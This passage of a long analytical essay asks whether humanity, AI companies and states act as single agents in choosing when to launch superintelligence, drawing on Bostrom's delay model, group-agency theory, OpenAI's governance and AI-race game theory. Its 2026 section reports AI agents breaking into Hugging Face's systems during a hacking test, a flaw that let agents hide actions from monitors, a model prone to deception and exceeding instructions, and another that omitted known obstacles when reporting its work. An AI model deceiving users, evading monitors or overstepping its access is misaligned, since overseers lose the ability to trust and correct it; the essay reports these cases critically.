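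A person who dies in a failed launch loses the chance of surviving a safer one later. Suppose a successful launch would let people live for ever, and research removes 10% of the risk each year they wait. A person with 40 years left would launch only once the risk fell to 19.2%. If success instead gave them a lifespan of 1,400 years, the threshold would be 18.6%. Making the lifespan infinite barely changes the threshold because an early success and a late one lead to the same endless life, so the person should maximise the chance of reaching it.

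Some critics deny that mortal people gain by hurrying. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that delay can't lead to more deaths if superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". Medical research can also continue without superintelligence, so it argues that sick people probably have a better chance if humanity holds back. This follows if a launch is almost certain to fail. In Bostrom's model, even the average person does best to wait 15 years if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year. Much of the apparent conflict between the interests of living people and those of the species is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous a launch would be.

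### How old is humanity?

Ord compares humanity's lifespan to a single human life to show how much we have to lose. Mammal species typically survive for about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. If we scale a million years down to an 80-year life, humanity is sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". On that scale, the 52-year delay lasts a day and a half, which seems a short time for a teenager to wait before doing something dangerous.

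However, humanity's age in this analogy depends on how long we assume it will last. If it lasted as long as its close relative *Homo erectus*, almost two million years, it would now be eight years old. If it lasted as long as Earth remains habitable, roughly a billion years, it would be six days old. If it had only another 10,000 years, as in the example above, it would be 76. Ord warns that humanity isn't a typical species, because it has a unique power both to destroy itself and to protect itself from threats that killed other species.

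There is also no obvious reason why a species should be more likely to die out next year at 700,000 years old than at 200,000. The comparison with a single organism suggests that it would be, because bodies wear out and a person of 70 can expect fewer remaining years than a person of 20.

### What biologists mean by an organism

People have compared societies to living bodies since at least Plato, according to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man with the sovereign as its soul. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer built much of his sociology on the idea that society is an organism. *Human societal development* reports that since the mid-1990s, some scientists have suggested that humans may be going through an evolutionary transition in individuality. In such a transition, independent organisms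 become parts of a new one, as single cells did when they formed the first bodies.

Biologists have fairly strict tests for whether a group counts as an organism. William Morton Wheeler, who introduced the term "superorganism" for insect colonies in the early twentieth century, thought colonies qualified partly because they act as a unit and stay separate from other colonies. *Revising the Superorganism* adds that they develop over time and, most importantly, that colonies of some species reproduce as a whole. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which Wheeler could find no purpose in an ant colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce more colonies.

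Humanity has never reproduced, though a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might one day count as offspring. Natural selection needs several humanities to act on, and so far there has been only one. Ant colonies that handled danger badly left fewer descendants, so today's colonies inherit ways of handling it well. No such process has prepared humanity to protect itself. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarises the work of the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who holds that adaptations of a whole group occur only in organisms and superorganisms.

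In 1989 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that a group resembles an organism to the extent that its members share the same reproductive fate. If no member can have more descendants at the expense of the others, each does best when the whole group does well. Groups seldom reach this state without suppressing internal conflict, which *Understanding tumor heterogeneity as functional compartments* also treats as a condition for becoming an organism. Honeybee workers, for example, can lay unfertilised eggs that would develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. Cancer develops when this kind of control fails in a body.

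People have children of their own and compete for the means to raise them. *Superorganismal anisogamy* defines a superorganism as a society whose breeding and non-breeding members depend on each other and have permanently different bodies. By that definition, a city full of specialists doesn't qualify, because a soldier can become a teacher and either can become a parent. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* also says that humans aren't superorganisms in the way some insects are, but it calls farming societies "economic superorganisms" because agriculture joins their members into one productive system.

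People differ in how long they can wait for advanced AI and in how much of the benefit they would receive, so a common interest in avoiding extinction doesn't give them a common interest in any particular launch date. Comparing humanity to a single organism seems natural in discussions of AI, perhaps because a launch that killed everyone would give all of humanity the same fate.

### How a swarm decides

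A honeybee swarm is a useful contrast because it makes a collective choice. When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. The biologist Thomas Seeley describes how they choose one in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010). A scout that finds a promising hollow returns and dances to indicate the hollow's direction and distance, for longer if the site is better. Other scouts visit and judge the site themselves before dancing for it. When roughly 20 or 30 scouts are at the same site together, they return and signal the rest of the swarm to warm up for flight.

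The swarm chooses a nest site once a quorum, a minimum number of scouts, has gathered there. The quorum doesn't have to be a majority of the scouts, let alone of the whole swarm. In one set of trials, Seeley and a colleague offered swarms four mediocre nest boxes and one excellent one, and the swarms chose the excellent box in four out of five trials.

This works because the bees want the same thing. Workers depend on the queen for the colony's future, so a scout gains nothing by advertising a bad site. But someone with shares in an AI company may gain a lot by advertising a risky launch, and a person with a fatal illness may prefer a launch that a healthy person would refuse. Scouts can also inspect a hollow before the swarm moves in, while nobody can visit a world with superintelligence and report back.

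The swarm also has to move together, and it turns back if it loses its queen on the way. A company, by contrast, can launch superintelligence without a quorum, and everyone else has to bear the consequences.

### The good of the whole and the good of its members

Even if humanity were an organism, its survival might not be good for the people in it. The species planner in the delay formula values a year of human existence the same whether eight billion or ten thousand people are alive, and whether they are free or enslaved. Suppose one launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, while another is certain to kill 99% of people but leaves the survivors just as safe from extinction. Humanity's expected survival time is 80,000 years after the first launch and 100,000 after the second, so the planner chooses the second.

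In the organism model, humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake. A planner who counts future generations has a better reason to care about survival, because those generations contain people whose lives can go well or badly. A body can shed skin cells without wronging them, because they have no experiences or plans. People have both, and it is hard to see how a goal of humanity's could matter if it didn't matter to any person.

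Neither Hobbes nor Spencer argued that a society's members should be sacrificed for the whole. Hobbes held that people create the state for their own protection, so a subject may resist a sovereign who tries to kill him. Spencer observed that a society has no mind apart from the minds of its members, and concluded that it exists for their benefit.

Others used the comparison less carefully. Fascist Italy's Charter of Labour (1927) began by declaring the nation an organism with a life and aims superior to those of its individual members. Officials in Nazi Germany invoked the health of the "national body" while doctors forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people.

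People could use the image of humanity as one organism to excuse sacrifices on either side of the AI debate. A government could accept millions of deaths in a launch that might secure the species' future. It could also defend a 52-year delay during which, in Bostrom's model, 73% of people now alive would die. The real share would be smaller because many people now alive are children. The launch may be harder to justify because it exposes people to a new danger, but in both cases a benefit to the species doesn't explain why individuals should accept the loss.

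Ord avoids some of these problems because his claim is evaluative, in the sense used earlier. He recommends the perspective of humanity as a way of thinking about ethics, not as a description of how the world behaves. This perspective includes the hundred billion people who came before us and those still to come. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2020), he admits that it can feel unnatural because "humanity is not a coherent agent". *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* goes further and argues that humanity already has a character, shows collective agency, and might one day count as a truly autonomous agent. That may be possible, but a planner who needs humanity to act as one agent before superintelligence arrives can't rely on it.

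### A body whose cells keep changing

During a long delay, the people who control the launch would grow old and others would replace them. Bostrom worries that each new cohort might postpone the launch again, much as a single person procrastinates. Someone who has decided to swim may hesitate at the edge of cold water, and again a minute later. Bostrom calculates that a constant discount rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. A person who treated a launch date this way could postpone it for ever.

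A succession of decision-makers could produce the same result without anyone being inconsistent. Healthy 20-year-olds already have the low death rate that Bostrom's model assumes after a successful launch, so they lose almost no life expectancy by waiting a year, and any progress on safety makes waiting worthwhile. They might sincerely plan to launch when they are 50. But if a new group of 20-year-olds is in charge by then, it will face the same choice and can make the same plan.

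For the first 52 years of the earlier example, this would suit the species planner too. After that, each further year of waiting would add more background risk than research removed, yet the newest cohort would have little reason to stop. Every cohort would also eventually die of ageing, which it had hoped to cure. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, but he worries more about it if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

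## Whether firms and states are agents

Unlike the human species, a company can hold a meeting, reach a decision and tell its staff to carry it out. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who proved the theorem about voting on reasons, argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation like this can be an agent in its own right. If so, a single-agent model of an AI company might be literally true, and the company could have a risk threshold that outsiders could discover.

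### What a group needs to be an agent

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out List and Pettit's three conditions:

- **Representations:** the agent has beliefs, or states that work like beliefs, about how things are.
- **Aims:** it has desires or preferences about how things should be.
- **Capacity to act:** it can process its beliefs and aims and act on them.

A very simple machine can meet these conditions. List and Pettit imagine a small robot that moves around a table, detects cylinders that have fallen over, and sets them upright. Nobody has to suppose that the robot is conscious.

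The conditions are harder to meet for anything with many beliefs and aims. The beliefs have to respond to evidence and fit together, and the actions have to serve the aims. The agent also has to keep meeting these conditions over time, or last year's decisions won't guide this year's. List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can do this.

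A group can't act as an agent by taking a majority vote on every question, since majority votes on related questions can leave it with contradictory views (the discursive dilemma). It needs a procedure that keeps its views consistent, even if that sometimes means overruling the majority. Members might check each new vote against the group's earlier commitments and reopen the question if the two conflict, or they might give different questions to different departments.

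Suppose an AI company launches a system whenever its safety team's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is below a limit set by the board. The team's estimate is 4% and the board's limit is 5%, so the company launches the system. But the safety team would personally accept a risk of no more than 1%, and the directors privately believe the risk is 10%, so all of them oppose the launch. The decision follows from the company's official estimate and limit, and nobody in the company holds both. An outsider could predict the launch better from those two numbers than from what anyone in the company wanted.

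This works only while people respect the procedure. Directors who saw where it was leading could cut the limit to 3% or raise it. If the estimate rises to 6% the following year and the board raises the limit to 7%, then does the same again the year after, the limit no longer guides the company's decisions or helps anyone predict them.

### The firm as a web of contracts

Many economists think that statements about what a company believes or wants are only shorthand. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts among individuals. Under these contracts, workers supply labour, investors supply money, and managers get the right to make certain decisions. Jensen and Meckling compared a firm's behaviour to that of a market, and thought it as mistaken to attribute motives to a firm as to the wheat market.

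The contract view is good at explaining decisions that are bad for the company as a whole. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a rushed launch has an equal chance of making it worth 160 or 20. The average is 90, so someone who owned the whole company would wait. But an executive might hold share options that pay out only on value above 100. Launching gives the executive an even chance of a payout based on a gain of 60, while waiting gives nothing. If the executive decides, the company launches. A model that treated the company as one agent maximising its own value would wrongly predict that it waits.

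Jensen and Meckling define the firm by its contracts, while a rival view defines it by the assets it owns. Gindis (2009) argues that both views either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to its parts. One reason to resist the reduction is that a company can keep a policy after everyone who wrote it has left. A defender of Jensen and Meckling can answer that the policy survives because new employees sign contracts that commit them to it.

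Both sides may be right. Contracts explain why people follow a procedure and when they will stop, while the theory of group agency describes what the organisation can do as long as they follow it. Whether a given AI company is an agent is then partly an empirical question, and the answer may change under pressure.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed a non-profit that controlled the commercial company. It had a duty to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and no obligation to protect investors' returns. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

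By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. By the end of Tuesday, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

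This counts against treating OpenAI as one agent, at least if that agent is the one described in its founding documents. The board had formal authority and made a decision, but the organisation didn't carry it out. Jensen and Meckling's theory explains the episode well. Employees could end their contracts, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many had a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

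On the other hand, OpenAI didn't split into separate interests. Nearly all its staff agreed on a single demand within days, and the company then resumed the same work under the same leader. Perhaps it was a fairly coherent agent throughout, and its documents were wrong about who made its decisions. But then nobody could have relied on those documents to predict whether it would stop a dangerous launch.

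The board did not say it was trying to stop a launch, so the crisis is weak evidence about what would happen if it did. Employees might have supported directors who showed them clear evidence of danger. A month later, in the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI still said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity.

### Who decides on a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision to release a powerful model among three bodies:

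| Body | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation |
| Chief executive, or a delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |

This looks like the structure that List and Pettit describe. Reports on what each model can do serve as beliefs, and the aim is to prevent severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the framework contains no risk threshold in the sense used here, so anyone who modelled OpenAI as an agent with a threshold of 2% would have to choose that number themselves. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive decides whether they do.

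The chief executive also appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. If one person's judgement decides every launch, the agent may be that person, and we would learn more from studying the chief executive's values than the company's. The board committee is the main safeguard against this. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in 2024 (Fortune, 2024), but he left later that year.

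Since then OpenAI has restructured, and the committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), the commercial company must consider only the mission when it makes safety decisions, and the committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that it had already delayed some releases. The OpenAI Foundation described the committee's remit as covering safety and security across all of OpenAI when it announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join. If the committee can delay releases against the chief executive's wishes, that is better evidence of a company-level procedure than anything in the framework's text.

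### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The events that followed tested whether OpenAI's stated policy determined its actions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra, its next major model, may have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability |
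| 18 August | It announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It classes Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| About 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News emerges that it has shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra |
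| 1 October | It resumes training |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Much of this is what we would expect from a single agent. OpenAI received evidence that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, and changed its plans at considerable cost. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety. In September OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and said the summer pause had put this commitment into action. It paused again later that month, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

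It is less clear that the written policy determined these decisions. In May OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that some training and testing of Astra was continuing under new security rules, while many other tasks remained on hold. The large run then restarted four days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical.

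OpenAI could say that the new rules were the Critical standard and that it stopped whatever fell short of them, and the two posts don't disprove this. But in the August post, OpenAI also promised to revise the framework, which suggests it was working out the standard while deciding what to do. A person can revise a plan when circumstances change and still be a consistent agent, provided the new plan constrains the next decision.

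The shelved update offers a partial test of that. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), also mentioned how the model reported its work to users. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model behaved about as well as the original Astra on most tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work.

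That resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. But the comparison is with the original Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the version OpenAI rejected. OpenAI didn't publish a number for either decision, so an outsider can't tell whether it applied the same standard twice or a looser one the second time.

OpenAI also had poor knowledge of what its own systems were doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. A group agent needs accurate beliefs about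 the world and about its own conduct, and OpenAI lacked some of the latter until this review.

Kenneth Silver notes that even if we show that a group is an agent, we still have to work out which of its behaviours count as actions. In the case of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to run the test, but no procedure within the company produced a decision to attack Hugging Face. It seems more accurate to call the attack an accident for which OpenAI may be responsible than something OpenAI did. If a launch of superintelligence failed, the launch could likewise be a company's action and the catastrophe an effect that nobody in the company chose.

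Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1, but that a private company should not have made the decision. Even if OpenAI fully met List and Pettit's conditions, that would show only that it can make decisions, not that it is entitled to make this one for everybody else.

### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

Political scientists have long argued about whether states are agents. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), the best-known study, explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after a standoff the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

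Allison's first model treats each state as a single rational actor. On this model, the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba because that was a cheap way to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons, and the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike.

The second model treats a state's behaviour as the output of large organisations that follow routines. The Soviet government wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the crews who built the sites laid them out as they did at home and did little to camouflage them. American analysts recognised the pattern in aerial photographs. The first model can't easily explain this, because a single planner who cared about secrecy would not have built the sites that way. The second model explains it as the result of crews following their usual procedures.

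In the third model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. American military chiefs wanted a large air strike, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a blockade. The outcome of such bargaining depends on who takes part and whom the president trusts, and it may be nobody's first choice.

The distinction between a state's decisions and those of people acting under it matters most when a subordinate can start a disaster. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, while Khrushchev was looking for a way out of the missile crisis. If the incident had led to nuclear war, it would have been misleading to say that the Soviet Union had accepted the risk of shooting down the plane. It would be similarly misleading to say that a state had accepted the risk of running an AI project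 if it funded the project but let a laboratory director choose when to run it.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison gave too little weight to the president, who chooses his advisers and decides which organisations to listen to. He also worried that blaming bureaucracy gives leaders an excuse for decisions they could have changed. In 1992 Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued that Allison's models were stated too loosely to support many of the predictions he drew from them. For example, routines can produce quite sophisticated behaviour, so an organisation that follows routines may still be pursuing its aims.

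### Are states people?

Allison's rational actor could be just a useful simplification. Alexander Wendt went further in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004), arguing that states really are intentional agents. A state keeps its treaties, debts and long-term policies when its officials change. The same policy could also result from many different combinations of individual beliefs, so we can't replace a statement about what France intends with a list of what particular French people intend. And because predictions based on states' intentions often succeed, Wendt thought it would be strange if those intentions were unreal. He was more cautious about whether states are organisms, and more cautious still about whether they are conscious.

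Colin Wight replied that only people act. He described the state as a structure that gives officials powers and limits their use, and argued that calling it a person hides which officials used those powers. Iver Neumann warned against reviving the idea of the state as an organism because of that idea's history.

List and Pettit accept Wendt's main claim without the speculation about consciousness. If the United States has aims but no experiences, it has no wellbeing apart from that of its people, so a social planner who has already counted every American's wellbeing has nothing to add for the country itself.

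### One country, several AI policies

Recent disputes over state AI laws in the United States illustrate Allison's third model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a spending bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

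ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly passing their own AI laws six months after the attempt. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 despite industry opposition. Colorado, however, replaced its AI law in May with a less demanding one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs a privacy organisation, argues that the president has no power to override state law in this way.

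Congress has that power but has not settled how to use it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed.

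Party doesn't fully predict where people stand. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. Governors of both parties have asked Congress for much the same division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Allison's third model would predict this, since in that model officials' views depend heavily on the office they hold.

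Policy towards China is divided too. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. In November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill. A single rational actor that wanted to stay ahead of China in AI might be expected to keep its best chips at home. A defender of the first model could reply that the administration wanted China to depend on American technology. That aim is coherent, but much of Congress had a different one.

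None of this shows that the United States can't be an agent. List and Pettit never required members to agree, and a person who hasn't made up their mind is still an agent. The American constitution also provides a way to settle disputes like these. Congress can pass a law, the president can sign or veto it, and courts can decide what it means. The difficulty is that the Justice Department sues states, states pass laws and officials approve exports before the country as a whole has a settled policy.

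For now, it makes sense to treat the United States as one agent when it ratifies a treaty or enforces a statute, because it has a procedure for doing so and usually keeps to the result. It makes much less sense to ask what probability of extinction from AI the United States would accept, because the president, Congress and the governors have not used any procedure that could settle that question for the country.

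### Humanity has no procedure

Humanity is less like a single agent than even a divided state is, because it has no constitution that could combine eight billion people's beliefs and aims into a single set. The United Nations has procedures for making decisions, but it is at best a group agent whose members are states. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly whatever its population, and any of five countries can veto a Security Council decision.

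Humanity might still become an agent. Pettit thinks a collection of people becomes one when it "gets its act together" and starts reasoning as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because it seems that a group must already be an agent to decide to reason together.

Individuals may be able to take the first steps towards forming a group before the group can decide anything. A few people can draft the rules of a club, and others can join one at a time until the club is able to make decisions. Small groups often form this way, but it would be much harder for all of humanity to do so, because some people would refuse to join and the launch of an advanced AI would affect them anyway.

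### Duties without an agent

Some philosophers think that an unorganised group can have duties even though it can't make decisions. In a well-known example from Virginia Held in 1970, passengers on an underground train watch one man attack another. No passenger could stop the attacker alone, but several could easily do it together. Held argued that the passengers can be responsible as a group for failing to act when the right action is obvious. When it isn't obvious, they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

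Bill Wringe has defended a similar view about the whole population of the world. The usual objection is that only agents can have obligations, because only agents can be guided by them. Wringe replies that a group can have an obligation that guides its members rather than the group itself. The world's people could together have an obligation to prevent a catastrophe, and that obligation would guide individuals, who are agents and can do their part.

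Stephanie Collins rejects this in *Group Duties* (2019). She argues that whoever has a duty must be able to take it into account when deliberating, and a group without a decision procedure can't deliberate. The passengers on the train therefore have only individual duties. Each should try to stop the attack by responding to what the others are doing, which may include helping to form a group that can act.

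Collins and Wringe could agree on what each passenger ought to do. Wringe thinks individual duties can exist because the group has an obligation, while Collins thinks they don't rest on any group obligation. Collins's view makes it easier to say who should act first, because what people can be expected to do depends on what they are able to do. The head of an AI company or a national leader can do far more than most people to set up a body that could decide about superintelligence. Wringe's view better captures the thought that letting a catastrophe happen would be humanity's failure, not just many small failures by individuals.

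Neither view supports the claim that humanity "accepts" the risk of advanced AI. Accepting a risk involves considering it and deciding to go ahead, which requires a procedure that humanity lacks. A duty can exist without one, at least on Wringe's account, just as a baby can owe tax on an inherited house but can't agree to a mortgage. Humanity might be failing in a duty to prevent a dangerous launch, but that isn't the same as agreeing to it, just as the passengers who sat still on the train didn't accept the attack on the victim's behalf.

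## What separate firms and states choose between them

Humanity may have no way to accept a risk, but firms and states can still impose one on it through their separate decisions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how several careful decision-makers can create a level of danger that none of them would have chosen for the whole group.

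### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back to make it safer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first to launch gets 100 and the other gets 40 if humanity survives. Extinction is worth 0 to both. A developer that races alone always launches first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of launching first, so survival is worth 70 on average. The probability of extinction is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 18% if both race. The table shows a developer's expected payoff from each choice.

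| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.98 × 70 = 68.6 | 0.90 × 40 = 36 |
| Race | 0.90 × 100 = 90 | 0.82 × 70 = 57.4 |

Racing gives each developer a better expected result whatever the other does, so both race, even though they know about the risk. Each then expects 57.4, although each could have had 68.6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A single owner of both companies would instead compare their combined results, 137.2 for holding back and 114.8 for racing, and hold both back.

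Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the developers cooperate. If the risk when both race rises above about 49%, a developer whose rival races does better to hold back and get 36. But a developer whose rival holds back still gets 90 by racing. One therefore races while the other holds back, and each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop racing.

Mutual restraint can last if racing alone is dangerous enough. Suppose the risk is 35% when one developer races and 50% when both do. Racing alone is then worth 65 to a developer, less than the 68.6 it gets when both hold back, so a developer that trusts the other to hold back will hold back too. But a developer that expects the other to race gets 35 by racing and 26 by holding back, so mistrust is enough to start a race.

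The developers could also change the payoffs for winning and losing. If they kept the original risks but agreed that the winner would get 75 and the loser 65, racing alone would yield only 67.5. Each developer would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

Developers could also watch each other. If one starts racing, its rival might notice in time and race too, which would leave both with a payoff of 57.4. With the original payoffs, holding back is better if the chance of the rival responding this way is above 66%.

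Writers disagree about which of these games describes the real race. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. *Against Racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive work) argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because international cooperation promises most of the same benefits with much smaller risks. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but if the real payoffs resemble those in the table, it gives neither side a reason to hold back before one is reached.

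### More teams and more information

The best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has n teams that each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

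A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and teams don't care who wins when e is 0. A single owner of all the teams would gain nothing by having one beat another, so it would choose complete safety and face no risk.

Separate teams behave differently. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all of them choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a disaster is now more likely if it does, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when

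s = µ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

When all the capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then slightly less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore overtakes if s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers s to Δ/e to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

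The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where µ is 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
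| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this table, extra teams raise the risk because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by being careless. Information about the teams' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead.

Both effects have exceptions. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Publishing everyone's capabilities can also reduce the danger when skill matters little and enmity is low. With µ and enmity both at 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

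Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, since lower enmity always reduces the risk in their model. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what its rivals do.

### Firms that can answer each other

Newer models of companies' and governments' choices have more realistic settings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

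Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. The two-developer game can show how this happens. If a world without superintelligence were worth 65 to each developer, both would prefer it to the 57.4 they get from racing. But neither could secure that world by dropping out, because the other would continue.

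*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's AI can advance at full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can pace themselves by staying level with the threshold, or they can race.

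Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single hazard rate, λ, and find three possibilities:

| Hazard rate | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
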